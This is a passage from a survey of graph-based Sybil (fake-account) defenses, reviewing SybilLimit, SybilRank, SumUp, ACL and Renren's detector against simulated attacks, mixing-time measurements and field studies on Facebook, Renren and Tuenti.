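The reply is convincing for SybilLimit, in which each user reaches their own verdicts. It is less convincing for SybilInfer, which assesses the whole network from one known honest identity, or for SumUp, in which one trusted user collects the votes. It also doesn't address the experiments on community structure, which didn't depend on targeting.

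### Which property is hardest to fake

If isolation is such an unreliable sign, another property of the network might work better. In 2013, Alvisi, Clement and colleagues, in *SoK*, compared four candidates by asking how many attack edges an attacker needs to keep each one looking normal. (The title stands for "systematization of knowledge", a type of survey in computer security.)

Their attacker builds a Sybil region that is an exact copy of the honest network, so nothing inside it looks artificial. If the honest network has *m* links, the attacker sends *m* friend requests from Sybils to honest users, mostly between popular accounts. Honest users accept each request with probability *p*, creating about *p* × *m* attack edges. The table shows how many attack edges are needed to hide the attack, and gives measurements from a Facebook network of 63,392 users in New Orleans. In the formula,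 φ is the conductance of the honest network.

| Property | Attack edges needed | Before attack | *p* = 0.01 | *p* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution of friend counts | 0 | | same shape | same shape |
| Longest distance between two users | 1 | 12 | 14 | 13 |
| Clustering coefficient | any number up to *m* | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| Conductance (estimated) | φ × *m* × log(1/φ) to *m* | 0.020 | 0.005 | 0.020 |

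The copy has the same distribution of friend counts as the original, so the attacker needs no attack edges to preserve it. One attack edge is enough to keep the longest distance from growing suspiciously. The clustering coefficient, which measures how often a person's friends are friends with each other, barely changes in the attack. It varies far more among honest networks, from 0.09 for Yahoo Messenger chats to 0.79 for film actors who have worked together.

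Only conductance forces the attacker to win many links. For the Facebook network, the formula gives about 64,000 links, using natural logarithms and omitting a constant that the theorem does not specify. Alvisi and colleagues conclude that Yu and colleagues chose the right property.

At *p* = 0.01, the attacker had 8,119 attack edges and the Sybil region had a conductance of about 0.005, which made it the most isolated large group in the network. At *p* = 0.1, the attacker had 81,434 attack edges and the region's conductance was about 0.047. An honest group with a conductance of about 0.020 was then more isolated than the Sybils, so a program that looked for the most isolated group would have flagged honest people as Sybils.

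### SybilLimit as more requests succeed

Alvisi and colleagues ran SybilLimit on the Facebook network while raising *p* from 0.01 toward 0.1. They ranked users from most to least trusted and measured the share of honest users near the top. SybilLimit was very effective at *p* = 0.01, but its performance fell quickly once the number of attack edges exceeded the theoretical limit.

This may be a result of the attack model, in which popular users receive proportionally more requests. An honest user with *d* friends therefore gains about *p* × *d*/2 attack edges, and a random walk leaves the honest region with probability *p*/(2 + *p*) at each step. About 8% of 16-step walks escape at *p* = 0.01, but 54% escape at *p* = 0.1, so most of the verifier's walks then end under the attacker's control.

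The number of attack edges is the number of requests times the acceptance rate *p*, so an attacker who sends a tenth as many requests at *p* = 0.1 gets as many edges as one who sends the full number at 0.01. The simulation measures how a given number of attack edges affects SybilLimit, but only observing real users can show how many requests attackers manage to send and how many are accepted.

Before these runs, Alvisi and colleagues removed users with fewer than five links, as SybilLimit requires. In a network of Wikipedia editors, this removed over 85% of the users, so even a defense that recognized every remaining honest user would cover only 14% of the original number. On a 2011 version of the DBLP co-author network, SybilLimit performed poorly at *p* = 0.01 even after this removal, although Yu and colleagues had reported good results on an earlier version.

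### Two links that defeat a community search

Alvisi and colleagues also tried the older kind of planted attack, with 50,000 attack edges and 10,000 Sybils. Mislove's program performed almost perfectly, much better than SybilLimit, SybilGuard and Gatekeeper. But Alvisi and colleagues proved that an attacker with only two attack edges can make Mislove's program accept any number of Sybils.

The attacker arranges the Sybils in a line and links each one to the next two. The first two Sybils also befriend the seed. Suppose that the seed now has ten friends, including these two, and that each of the honest ones has at least four links. The program adds whichever neighbor gives the group the lowest conductance:

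- At the start the group is the seed alone. All ten of its links lead out, so its conductance is 10/10.
- The first Sybil has only three links, fewer than any other neighbor, so adding it gives the lowest conductance, 11/13.
- The second Sybil has two links into the group and two out of it. Adding it leaves the number of outward links at 11 and raises the total to 17.
- Each later Sybil along the line does the same, so the conductance falls to 11/21, 11/25 and so on.

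An honest friend of the seed has one link into the group and at least three out of it, so adding one always gives a worse conductance than adding the next Sybil. After 1,000 Sybils, the conductance is below 0.003, and the program still has not accepted any honest friends. Unlike SybilLimit, Mislove's program has no proven limit on Sybils per attack edge. The ordinary planted test didn't show this difference because its Sybils were not arranged to exploit the program.

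### Attacks that unfold over time

All these tests examine a network at a single moment. Real users make and lose friends, and attackers can replace their accounts. *Exploiting Temporal Dynamics in Sybil Defenses* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2015) showed that an attacker can take advantage of these changes without ever exceeding the permitted number of attack edges.

The attack on SybilLimit targets the balance condition, which limits how many suspects each of the verifier's tails can admit. This limit rises with the average number admitted per tail. SybilLimit also lets users replace their registered keys. The attacker registers some Sybils at tails in the honest region, gets the verifier to accept them, replaces their keys with those of new Sybils, and repeats. Each round raises the average and therefore the limit, so the tails that the attacker controls can admit more Sybils at once.

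Liu and colleagues calculate that this takes on the order of *n*/(*w* × *r*) attack edges, where *w* is the length of each walk and *r* is the number of walks per user. SybilLimit was supposed to withstand about *n*/*w* attack edges. With a million users, 10,000 walks each and 10 steps per walk, the requirement falls from about 100,000 attack edges to about ten, ignoring constants. In a simulation on a Facebook network of 46,952 users, ten malicious users with 80 attack edges in total raised the limit round after round, and the number of accepted Sybils grew with it. The theorem's guarantee can therefore fail over time even if its premises hold at every moment.

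The links in this network represented interactions between users. Researchers had recommended such links because they are harder to fake than friend requests, but the links also change more often. Liu and colleagues model an attacker who can maintain only a fixed number of relationships and lets some lapse to start others. Half of the honest users never respond to the attacker.

They applied this model to SybilInfer in an artificial network with 1,000 honest users, 1,000 Sybils and 100 attack edges. After each round of detection, the attacker kept the links of the Sybils that had escaped and moved the others to new honest users. Over ten rounds, SybilInfer made more mistakes and the Sybils came closer to the seed. The attacker doesn't need to know who the seed is, because the pattern of detections reveals its location. This makes the targeted attack of Viswanath and colleagues more plausible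 against a defense with one fixed seed.

Some defenses can harm honest users. Ostra, a messaging system, gives each link a credit balance. When a recipient marks a message as unwanted, Ostra reduces the balance of every link along the message's path. Sybils can therefore spam one person until all of that person's links run out of credit and honest messages no longer get through. In a simulation with 1,000 honest users, 100 Sybils and 40 attack edges, the attacker cut off a victim with fewer links than there were attack edges. Against a better-connected victim, the attacker succeeded by replacing exhausted attack edges with new ones.

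Liu and colleagues suggest that SybilLimit could process new registrations in batches, or ignore a registration slot if its key changes unusually often. They acknowledge that both measures only slow the attack, and batches would also make honest newcomers wait. For SybilInfer, they propose using several random seeds and changing them regularly, so that an attacker's knowledge of their location soon goes out of date.

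## Measurements and field tests on real social networks

The simulations did not establish how quickly random walks mix in real networks, how many strangers an attacker can befriend, or how real Sybils connect to one another and to everyone else. Between 2009 and 2015, researchers measured all three, some with access to a social network's internal records.

### Mixing times in the hundreds of steps

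Mohaisen, Yun and Kim, in *Measuring the Mixing Time of Social Graphs* (2010), measured mixing directly in networks of 4,158 to 1.1 million people. They measured the distance between the distribution of a random walker's position after a given number of steps and its long-run distribution. At a distance of 0.1, the chance of finding the walker in any given set of people is within ten percentage points of its long-run value. SybilLimit's proof requires a far stricter distance of about 1/*n*.

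They used two methods. In the first, they started a random walk at one person, calculated the exact probability of each position after every step, and recorded the distance. They repeated this for 1,000 random starting points, and for every person in three small networks of physicists. Because mixing time depends on the worst starting point, the time measured from any one person is a lower bound on the mixing time.

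The second method reduces the whole network to one number, *μ*, the second largest eigenvalue (ignoring signs) of the table of step probabilities. It gives the rate at which the most persistent trace of the starting point fades. For DBLP, the co-author network, *μ* is about 0.9975, so 78% of that trace is left after 100 steps. A standard inequality converts *μ* into a lower bound:

mixing time ≥ *μ* ÷ (2 × (1 − *μ*)) × ln(1 ÷ (2 × distance)).

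For DBLP at a distance of 0.1, this is 199 × 1.61, or about 320 steps.

Mohaisen and colleagues report lower bounds for this distance of about 1,500 to 2,500 steps for LiveJournal and 100 to 400 for DBLP, YouTube and Facebook. Yu and colleagues had used 10 steps for LiveJournal and 15 for DBLP. The true values for LiveJournal and Facebook may be even higher, because Mohaisen and colleagues sampled a million people from each by searching outward from one person, which tends to select a part of the network that mixes quickly.

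The gap is larger if the proof is taken literally, with a distance of 1/*n*. The same formula then gives about 2,500 steps for DBLP's 614,981 people. With walks that long, the bound on escaping walks would reach 1 at about 245 attack edges, compared with 41,000 for walks of 15 steps. SybilLimit would also have to accept on the order of thousands of Sybils per attack edge, no better than SybilGuard.

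In practice the damage was smaller, for two reasons. First, most people are much better starting points than the worst one. In one of the Facebook samples, walks from the best tenth of starting points came within 0.00001 of the long-run distribution after 100 steps, while the bound for the worst was about 0.01. Even so, most starting points in most of the networks needed more than 10 or 15 steps. Second, SybilLimit worked at much larger distances from the long-run distribution than its proof requires. In *Keep your friends close* (2011), Mohaisen, Hopper and Kim ran it without an attacker and lengthened the walks until honest users accepted nearly all other honest users. A distance of about 1/4 was enough for 99% acceptance, which took 30 steps in a network of 4,158 relativity researchers.

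Walks of 30 steps instead of 10 would let in about three times as many Sybils per attack edge, which would weaken SybilLimit substantially but not break it. With only 10 steps, SybilLimit accepted about 97% of honest users on DBLP, though the test used a sample of 10,000 people, a sixtieth of the network. The measurements refute fast mixing in the form the proof uses, but they are weaker evidence that slow mixing alone would have made SybilLimit useless.

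### Stronger trust, slower mixing

The networks otherwise best suited to Sybil defense were among the slow ones. The table gives lower bounds at a distance of 0.1, calculated with the formula above from the eigenvalues that Mohaisen and colleagues list. These bounds differ slightly from the rounded ranges in the paper, and the bound for one Facebook sample falls below its range.

| Network | People | What a link means | Minimum steps |
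|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia votes | 7,066 | One editor voted on another | 7 |
| Facebook, two samples | 1,000,000 each | Friendship on the site | 45 and 100 |
| DBLP | 614,981 | Joint publication | 320 |
| YouTube | 1,134,890 | Contact on the site | 400 |
| High-energy physics | 11,204 | Joint publication | 450 |
| LiveJournal, two samples | 1,000,000 each | Contact on the site | 1,300 and 2,600 |

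A random walk mixes in far fewer steps on a graph of votes on Wikipedia editors than on a graph of physicists who have written papers together, even though co-authors usually know each other and voters may never have met the editors they vote on. In *Keep your friends close*, Mohaisen and colleagues attribute this to communities. Researchers publish repeatedly with a few colleagues, so a walk has to pass through one close-knit group after another. Links that take no effort to make can connect any two people, which creates shortcuts between groups.

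LiveJournal is an exception to this pattern because it mixes most slowly, even though its users can link to people they have never met. The networks also differ in size and in how many links people have, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of trust.

Mohaisen and colleagues ran SybilLimit on a sample of Facebook users, keeping a link only if the two people had interacted often enough. Compared with the plain friendship network, the people were the same and only the standard for a link had changed. The walks had to be longer on the interaction network before honest users accepted one another.

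This puts two of SybilLimit's premises, fast mixing and few attack edges, in conflict. Requiring strong links makes attack edges rarer but slows mixing. Weak links allow short walks, but strangers can get them most easily.

### The people whom trimming removes

Yu and colleagues had tested SybilLimit only after removing users with fewer than five links. To see how much this mattered, Mohaisen and colleagues removed poorly connected people from DBLP in stages. At 100 steps, the worst-case distance fell from about 0.2 to 0.03. The network also shrank from 614,981 people to 145,497, so about three quarters of the original network would have been unable to join.

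The worst starting point determines a network's mixing time, so a few poorly connected people can make it long. For example, a researcher may have published only once, with a co-author who has only one other collaborator. A random walk that starts with this researcher can step back and forth along the chain before it reaches the rest of the network. Trimming deletes such people, which greatly lowers the measured mixing time without making anyone better connected.

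It also hides the cost. The deleted people do not appear in the results as mistakes, although, as Alvisi and colleagues point out, the defense in effect treats them as Sybils. Their figures for four networks show how much the price and the benefit vary:

| Network | People before | People after | Share removed | Conductance before | Conductance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, New Orleans | 63,392 | 40,757 | 36% | 0.020 | 0.023 |
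| DBLP, 2011 | 718,115 | 191,172 | 73% | 0.016 | 0.020 |
| Epinions, product reviewers | 26,588 | 5,624 | 79% | 0.020 | 0.040 |
| Wikipedia editors | 92,117 | 13,069 | 86% | 0.047 | 0.333 |

Trimming raised the Wikipedia network's conductance about sevenfold, but DBLP's by only a quarter. Removing people on the periphery does not fix sparse connections between large communities that are well connected internally. This may be why SybilLimit still performed poorly on the 2011 version of DBLP after trimming.

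### How readily people accept strangers

The other main premise is that attackers can't get many attack edges. Leyla Bilge and colleagues tested it in *All Your Contacts Are Belong to Us* (2009), a study of automated identity theft. They copied the profiles of existing social network users and sent friend requests to those users' contacts. SybilGuard's exchange of secret keys is meant to prevent this kind of impersonation. Alvisi and colleagues cite the study as evidence that people accept fake identities much more often than designers of Sybil defenses had expected.

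For *The Socialbot Network* (2011), Boshmaf, Muslukhov and colleagues ran 102 automated accounts on Facebook for eight weeks. The accounts had attractive profile photos and posted random quotations. They first befriended one another so they would not look new and friendless, and later cut those links.

The bots sent their first friend requests to 5,053 randomly chosen users, of whom 976 (19.3%) accepted. The acceptance rate was 22.3% for bots with female profiles and 15.9% for those with male profiles. Over the next six weeks, the bots sent requests to 3,517 friends of their new friends. Of these, 54.6% accepted, and the rate rose to about 80% among people who had many friends in common with the bot.

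That increase is a problem for the theory behind the graph defenses, which assumes that each attack edge takes real effort to get. On Facebook, the first few links made later ones much easier to get.

Facebook's automated defenses did little to interfere with the bots. The company blocked 20 of the bots, and Boshmaf and colleagues found that it did so because users had reported them as spam. Each bot sent at most 25 requests a day to avoid CAPTCHAs.

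These acceptance rates can be used to estimate how long a damaging attack would take. In the simulation by Alvisi and colleagues that overwhelmed SybilLimit, the attacker had 81,434 attack edges in a network of 63,392 people. Creating that many edges at a 19.3% acceptance rate would take about 422,000 requests, which 102 bots could send in about five and a half months. At 54.6%, the bots would need two months. These estimates assume that the rates would hold and that nobody would block the bots, and neither is certain when each user receives several requests.

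An attacker could also buy the links. *Íntegro* (Boshmaf, Logothetis and colleagues, 2015) reports that an underground market offered connections to 1,000 users for $26 or less. At $26, an attacker could reach SybilLimit's limit of about 100,000 attack edges in a network of a million users for about $2,600.

The bot study has two limitations. It left out people who had no friends on Facebook or hid their friend lists, and people who hide their lists may also be warier of strangers. More importantly, no bot tried to obtain the secret key that friends must exchange in the design by Yu and colleagues. The results apply to graph defenses that run on a social network's existing friend lists, which is the obvious way to deploy one at scale.

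### Sybils on Renren

The best evidence of how real attackers behaved, as opposed to experiments showing what they could do with bots, comes from the social network Renren, which had 120 million users at the time. *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* analyzes the links of 667,723 accounts that Renren had banned as Sybils between 2008 and February 2011.

Most of these accounts were linked only to honest users, not to any other Sybil. The paper gives the share as "over 70%" in one place and 80% in another, and its figures for the largest connected group imply about 86%.

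The remaining Sybils formed 7,094 separate groups, 98% of which had fewer than ten members. These were the five largest:

| Sybils in group | Links between Sybils | Attack edges | Attack edges per Sybil |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63,541 | 134,941 | 9,848,881 | 155 |
| 631 | 1,153 | 1,040,745 | 1,649 |
| 68 | 67 | 7,761 | 114 |
| 51 | 50 | 15,349 | 301 |
| 37 | 40 | 14,431 | 390 |

In the largest group, about 97% of the members' links led to honest users, so its conductance was about 0.97, whereas the defenses look for groups with conductance close to zero. Every group on Renren had more attack edges than internal links.

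SybilLimit's guarantee gives no protection in this situation. SybilLimit accepts about 10 Sybils per attack edge in a network of a million users, and somewhat more in one the size of Renren. With 9.8 million attack edges, its bound would be at least 98 million Sybils. The group had only 63,541, so SybilLimit could accept all of them without exceeding the bound.

Renren's users turned down most friend requests from Sybils, accepting an average of 26% in a sample of 1,000 Sybils, compared with 79% of requests from normal users. But even at a 26% acceptance rate, a Sybil could create 155 attack edges by sending about 600 requests. Renren required a CAPTCHA only from users who sent 50 or more requests in a day, so a Sybil could have sent all 600 in under two weeks without seeing one. The defenses need attack edges to be few, and a low acceptance rate does not ensure this when Sybils can easily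 send many requests.

The attackers also had little reason to link their accounts to one another. Most of them wanted to advertise, and by default only a user's friends can post on that user's page, so they needed attack edges, or links to real users, to reach an audience. The largest group of Sybils alone reached about 6.5 million people.

The links that did exist between Sybils seem to have been mostly accidental. In a sample of 1,000 Sybils from the largest group, links to other Sybils appeared at random points in nearly every account's history. Attackers building a network of Sybils on purpose would probably have linked the accounts to each other before approaching honest users. The software attackers used to manage Sybils may explain the accidental links. Three such programs search for popular users and send them friend requests. A successful Sybil has many friends and so looks popular,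 which means another Sybil's software would sooner or later send it a request, and 80% of Sybils accepted every request they received.

The way Renren caught the accounts could have affected these findings. A behavioral detector caught about 100,000 of them, partly by looking for accounts whose friends did not know each other, so it was more likely to find isolated accounts than members of a tight group. The other 560,000 came from older methods such as spam thresholds, keyword scans and user reports, which have no obvious bias of this kind. Accounts that had not yet done anything suspicious are missing from the data. The 2014 journal version of *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* also warns against assuming that Sybils behave this way on every network.

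The journal version connects Renren to the measurements of mixing time. Those measurements had already shown that networks with strong trust don't mix fast, so graph defenses might still work only on large networks with weaker trust, like Renren. But Renren didn't meet the defenses' other assumption, that there are few attack edges.

### Five defenses against a simple attack

Alvisi and colleagues simulated the Renren pattern on their Facebook network, giving each Sybil many honest friends and no Sybil friends. The table lists each defense's detection score, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing.

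| Defense | Score |
|---|---|
| Gatekeeper | 0.49 |
| SybilLimit | 0.45 |
| SybilGuard | 0.44 |
| ACL | 0.37 |
| Mislove's program | 0.34 |

ACL, named after its inventors Andersen, Chung and Lang, is a random-walk method in which the walker keeps returning to the trusted seed. It did worse than SybilLimit here, although it had withstood heavier attacks than SybilLimit in Alvisi and colleagues' other simulations. They had recommended ACL earlier in the same paper and proved a guarantee for it.

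All five scores are below 0.5, so the defenses were slightly to considerably worse than guessing. A plausible reason is that a walk reaches a Sybil with many friends across the network more easily than an honest person with a few friends in one part of it, so these defenses rate the Sybil as better connected to the community.

The attacker only has to send a lot of friend requests. This takes no knowledge of graph theory, and the attacker doesn't have to find the seed, copy the honest network or arrange Sybils in a special pattern, as in the more elaborate attacks that researchers had simulated. Alvisi and colleagues compare the defenses to the Maginot Line, the French fortifications that the German army went around in 1940.

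They still see some value in the graph methods. Suppose a network also bans accounts when people decline more than half of their friend requests, and honest users accept one in ten requests from Sybils. Only other Sybils are sure to accept, so to avoid a ban, a Sybil would need several links to other Sybils for every attack edge. This would push attackers back toward the isolated clusters that graph defenses can find. But if people accepted more than half of a Sybil's requests, as they did in the later weeks of the Facebook experiment, the rule would not force it to link to other Sybils.

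### SybilRank at Tuenti

*Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services* (2012), by Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues, describes a much more successful field test. They built SybilRank and tried it on Tuenti, then the leading social network in Spain. Tuenti employed 14 people full-time to inspect suspicious accounts, mostly ones that other users had reported. Only about 5% of the accounts they inspected were fake.

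SybilRank does not decide who is a Sybil. It produces a ranking, so that the inspectors can start with the most suspicious accounts. Unlike SybilLimit, it runs on the company's own computers with a complete map of the network. It works as follows:

1. The company picks some accounts that its staff have checked, and divides a fixed amount of "trust" among them.
2. In each round, every account splits all the trust it has equally among its friends and receives a share from each of them.
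3. After about log *n* rounds, the program stops.
4. It divides each account's trust by its number of friends and ranks the accounts by the result.

Stopping the spread of trust early is essential. Cao and colleagues illustrate this with a network of five honest accounts and four Sybils, with a single attack edge between the two groups. They give 324 units of trust to each of two honest accounts. After four rounds, the honest accounts have between 30 and 48 units per friend, and the Sybils have between 5 and 18. If the rounds continue, trust keeps flowing over the attack edge until every account has 27 units per friend, and the ranking no longer separates honest accounts from Sybils.

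Dividing by the number of friends prevents an attacker from raising a Sybil's rank by linking it to a hundred others. If attack edges are placed at random and the honest region mixes fast, at most O(log *n*) Sybils per attack edge can rank above honest users. This bound is of the same kind as SybilLimit's and also relies on attack edges being scarce. Cao and colleagues argue that this assumption is reasonable for their target, large numbers of cheap, low-effort accounts.

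Viswanath and colleagues had found that earlier defenses worked poorly when honest communities had few links between them. SybilRank handles this case better. At Tuenti, a program first divided the network into 595 communities. Staff inspected four accounts in each, and those that passed became seeds. Trust therefore started in every community and did not have to reach all of them through the few links between them.

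Tuenti's network had 11.3 million accounts and 1.4 billion links in August 2011. Cao and colleagues removed links from accounts with extremely many friends and set aside very new users, who had not had time to make friends. They then inspected accounts from the bottom of the ranking upward. The lowest 2,000 were all fake. Above these, they checked 100 random accounts from each block of 50,000. Nearly all of the lowest 50,000 were fake, as were about 90% of the lowest 200,000. At that rate, Tuenti's staff could find some 180,000 fake accounts in about 570 hours, compared with about 10,300 hours using user reports.

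Above the lowest 200,000, the share of fakes fell abruptly to about 50% and then to about 10%. Cao and colleagues explain that Sybils with many real friends can rank high, which they call a limitation of SybilRank on any network where fakes can easily befriend real users. They also estimated how many fakes SybilRank had missed, but Tuenti did not allow them to publish the number. A low rank was therefore a reliable sign of a fake account, but the test can't show what share of Tuenti's fakes ranked low, or whether most of them had few attack edges.

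Cao and colleagues also tried to check the premise about mixing. In Tuenti's 25 largest communities, walks from random users usually came close to the long-run distribution in fewer than 100 steps, while walks from known Sybils took much longer. This difference would be expected if few links connect Sybils to everyone else. However, SybilRank had caught the known Sybils, and it catches accounts that are poorly connected to the seeds, so well-connected Sybils would not have been in the sample.

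### The effect of invitations

Tuenti's Sybils were quite different from Renren's. Among Tuenti's 50,000 lowest-ranked accounts, fakes were rarely isolated from each other. Many belonged to large groups with a simple, tree-like structure, and 80% had at most ten friends, whereas the Sybils in Renren's largest group averaged 155 honest friends each.

Cao and colleagues point to Tuenti's invitation-only registration. A new Renren account starts with no links, and its first link is likely to be an attack edge, whereas a new Tuenti account starts with a link to whoever invited it. An attacker with one Tuenti account can use it to invite a second, which can invite a third, and so on. Each of these invitations links two Sybils without adding an attack edge, so the attacker builds the kind of isolated cluster that the theorems describe. Chains of invitations would also produce a tree-like pattern.

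The invitation rule has less effect on what accounts do after they join. A Sybil on Tuenti could send friend requests just as it could on Renren, and the fakes that SybilRank ranked too high had evidently done so. Invitations may ensure that Sybils are linked to one another, but they don't limit the number of attack edges.

Part of the contrast between the two networks may come from how the researchers found the Sybils. SybilRank picks out accounts with few links to honest users, so its lowest-ranked accounts were bound to look isolated from those users. Most of the Renren Sybils were found by methods that ignored the graph. Tuenti may also have had many Sybils like Renren's, but ranked higher, where the inspectors could not easily find them.

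SybilRank did worse in a later test at Tuenti. Boshmaf, Logothetis and their coauthors ran it alongside Íntegro, a system meant to improve on it, and inspected the 20,000 lowest-ranked accounts. Only 43% of those in SybilRank's ranking were fake, compared with nearly 100% of the lowest 50,000 in the first test. Boshmaf and colleagues describe Tuenti as open to everyone, so the company may have dropped the invitation rule between the tests, which could explain the decline. Another possible explanation is that Tuenti had been using SybilRank itself, and its staff may already have removed the fakes that were easiest to find.

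## Repairs to the graph defenses and how they were tested

The field measurements showed that large honest networks don't mix fast and that attackers on ordinary social networks can get plenty of attack edges, which contradicted two assumptions of the graph defenses. One repair covers only a single community, where mixing should be faster. Another lets Sybils in but limits how much they can do. The rest add information about how accounts behave.

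### Ranking only the seed's own community

Alvisi and colleagues proposed giving each user a list of trustworthy accounts from their own community, with as many accounts as the user needs, instead of classifying everybody. For example, someone who wants a few hundred people to store backups doesn't need to know whether a million others are trustworthy.

The method, ACL, uses a calculation called personalized PageRank. A walker starts at the seed. At each step it jumps back to the seed with probability α, and otherwise moves to a random friend of the current account. ACL calculates the share of time the walker spends at each account in the long run, divides this by the account's number of friends, and ranks accounts by the result. With α = 0.001, the walker takes 1,000 steps between jumps on average. Because every jump leads to the seed, an attacker can't attract jumps by creating more accounts.

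Alvisi and colleagues proved a guarantee for a community *S* of honest users with mixing time τ. It has three conditions:

- The numbers of friends in the honest region follow a power law, so most people have few friends and a few have very many.
- The jump probability α is 1/(10τ).
- The number of links that lead out of *S* is o(|*S*|/τ), where |*S*| is the number of members.

For most members of *S*, the first |*S*| places in a ranking that starts from that member are then almost all filled by members of *S*. Only the community has to mix fast, not the whole network.

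The last condition is demanding because it limits the combined number of attack edges and links to honest outsiders. Ignoring constants, a community of 10,000 people with 20 friends each and a mixing time of 20 steps can have well under 500 links leading out of it, which corresponds to a conductance below 0.0025. The most isolated group that Alvisi and colleagues found in any of their four test networks had a conductance of about 0.016. Real communities may therefore rarely meet the condition, so the experiments matter more than the theorem.

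In those experiments, the attacker again added a copy of the honest network and sent friend requests that honest users accepted with probability *p*. On the Facebook network, ACL did about as well at *p* = 0.05 as SybilLimit did at *p* = 0.01. ACL also ranked all 63,392 users, while SybilLimit covered only those left after trimming. ACL did well on DBLP without trimming, while SybilLimit did poorly there even with it.

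As with SybilLimit, the guarantee excludes some users next to the Sybil region. This affects few people if everyone makes their own list. But a company that merges lists from many seeds to cover a whole network, as SybilRank did at Tuenti, also includes those users' lists. Alvisi and colleagues warn that these lists could concentrate enough trust on a small group of Sybils to put them at the top of the merged list. They knew of no proof that rules this out, although they found SybilRank's practical results encouraging.

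ACL also depends on attack edges being scarce around the community, so it failed in the simulation of Renren's attackers.

### Limiting the votes that cross each link

*Sybil-Resilient Online Content Voting* (Tran, Min and colleagues, 2009) presented SumUp, which counts votes on content such as videos or news stories and limits how many can arrive over each link, without trying to identify Sybils. Every vote has to travel along a path of links from the voter to a trusted vote collector. If each link could carry only one vote, an attacker with 100 attack edges could cast at most 100 votes, even with a million accounts. However, a collector with ten friends could then receive only ten votes.

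SumUp therefore gives more capacity to links near the collector. The collector starts with about as many tickets as it expects votes, and the tickets spread outward as they do in Gatekeeper. With six tickets and two friends, for example, the collector gives three to each friend, who keeps one and passes on two. Links that carry more tickets can carry more votes, and every link beyond the ticket holders can carry exactly one vote.

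An attack edge is therefore worth one vote unless it lies among the ticket holders. If attack edges are placed at random, the probability that any of them does is at most

number of attack edges × number of tickets ÷ number of users.

With 100 attack edges, 1,000 tickets and a million users, this is 10%. The method works because few people vote on any one item. On the news site Digg, 99% of popular articles had fewer than 4,000 votes, which is about 1% of the number of active users.

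Tran and colleagues tested SumUp by adding 100 attack edges to networks from YouTube and Flickr and to an artificial network. SumUp let in about one bogus vote per attack edge, even when a tenth of honest users voted. SybilLimit, which they adapted for voting, let in about 30 per edge on YouTube. SumUp collected more than 90% of honest votes when fewer than 1% of honest users voted.

In the next test, one of the collector's own four links was an attack edge. With 400 honest voters, the attacker cast 800 votes. SumUp responds by reducing the capacity of links that carried votes the collector marks as bogus, and eventually removes those links. The attacker's votes fell to 97 in the next round and to zero after about 22 rounds. SumUp slowly restores removed links so that honest users don't lose their votes for good, but this also lets the attacker back in.

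The field evidence is weaker. Tran and colleagues applied SumUp to Digg's past votes, with the site's founder as the vote collector, and looked for popular articles for which SumUp collected unusually few of the votes. Nobody had a list of Digg's Sybils, so they inspected samples by hand. Of 30 articles for which SumUp had collected less than half of the votes, 15 showed no obvious sign of attack, and 10 had many voters who had registered on the day the article appeared.

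Most of the suspicious articles had many votes from accounts outside the main connected part of the network. SumUp can't collect these votes because no path leads from those voters to the collector. The test therefore mostly found accounts with no useful links, so it shows little about attackers who have attack edges. Only five articles had the pattern expected from the theory, in which one voter was linked to about 30 similarly named accounts that all voted for the same article.

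A limit of one vote per attack edge would not have restrained the attackers on Renren, because each account casts only one vote on an item and the Sybils in the largest group averaged 155 attack edges each. SumUp can ignore all but three of the links that lead to an account, but a Sybil needs only one to vote. The proof also assumes that the network is an expander, in which every large group has many links to the rest. The later measurements of slow mixing contradict this assumption for many real networks.

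### Renren's behavioral detector

Renren took a different approach and looked at how accounts make friends. *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* describes a detector that flags an account if it meets three conditions:

- People accept fewer than half of its friend requests.
- It sends more than 20 requests per time interval.
- Its clustering coefficient is below 0.01, so hardly any of its friends are friends with each other.

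(In the published formula the second condition is "fewer than 20", but in the accompanying data the accounts above 20 are the Sybils.) The clustering coefficient averaged 0.0386 for normal users and 0.0006 for Sybils, which befriend strangers from all over the network.

On 1,000 known Sybils and 1,000 normal accounts, the rule caught 98.7% of the Sybils and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the normal accounts. A support vector machine, a standard machine-learning classifier, did about as well. In August 2010, Renren deployed a version of the detector that adjusts its thresholds automatically.

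These figures probably overstate the rule's accuracy. Renren had already caught the 1,000 Sybils by other means, so the sample leaves out any that were good at hiding. False alarms are also a problem at Renren's scale. Wrongly flagging 0.5% of its 120 million users would affect 600,000 people, nearly as many as all the Sybils Renren had banned since 2008. The rate in operation may have been lower, since the estimate rests on only five mistakes among 1,000 accounts and the thresholds changed over time.

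An attacker can also escape the rule just by sending requests more slowly, because it flags only accounts that meet all three conditions. Alvisi and colleagues point out that the attacker could instead send some of the requests to other Sybils. These will accept and can befriend one another, which raises both the acceptance rate and the clustering coefficient.

### How many Sybil links an acceptance rule requires

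Padding the acceptance rate in this way puts the attacker at a disadvantage because it requires linking Sybils together. Alvisi and colleagues calculated the size of that disadvantage.

Suppose a site bans any account if people accept less than a share *T* of its requests. Honest users accept a Sybil's requests with probability *p*, which is lower than *T*, and other Sybils always accept. To get *a* attack edges, the Sybil has to send about *a*/*p* requests to honest users. It also sends *s* requests to other Sybils. In total, people accept *a* + *s* of its *a*/*p* + *s* requests, so it avoids a ban if

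(*a* + *s*) ÷ (*a*/*p* + *s*) ≥ *T*.

Multiplying out and collecting the terms gives

*a* ÷ *s* ≤ *p*(1 − *T*) ÷ (*T* − *p*).

With *p* = 0.1 and *T* = 0.5, the right-hand side is 0.05 ÷ 0.4, or 1/8, so the Sybil needs eight links to other Sybils for every attack edge. One attack edge takes ten requests, and eight more requests to Sybils bring the total to nine acceptances out of eighteen, or 50%. Alvisi and colleagues give seven, apparently because they treat 1/8 as the attack edges' share of all the Sybil's links. With seven, the Sybil would have eight acceptances out of seventeen, or 47%, and the site would ban it.

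The table shows how the requirement changes with *p* when *T* is 0.5. The last column gives the highest conductance a group of Sybils can have if all its members obey the rule. This limit follows from the ratio in the formula because each link between two Sybils counts twice in the group's total.

| Honest users accept | Sybil links needed per attack edge | Highest conductance of the group |
|---|---|---|
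| 10% | 8 | 0.06 |
| 20% | 3 | 0.14 |
| 26% (Renren) | 1.8 | 0.21 |
| 40% | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| 50% or more | none | no limit |

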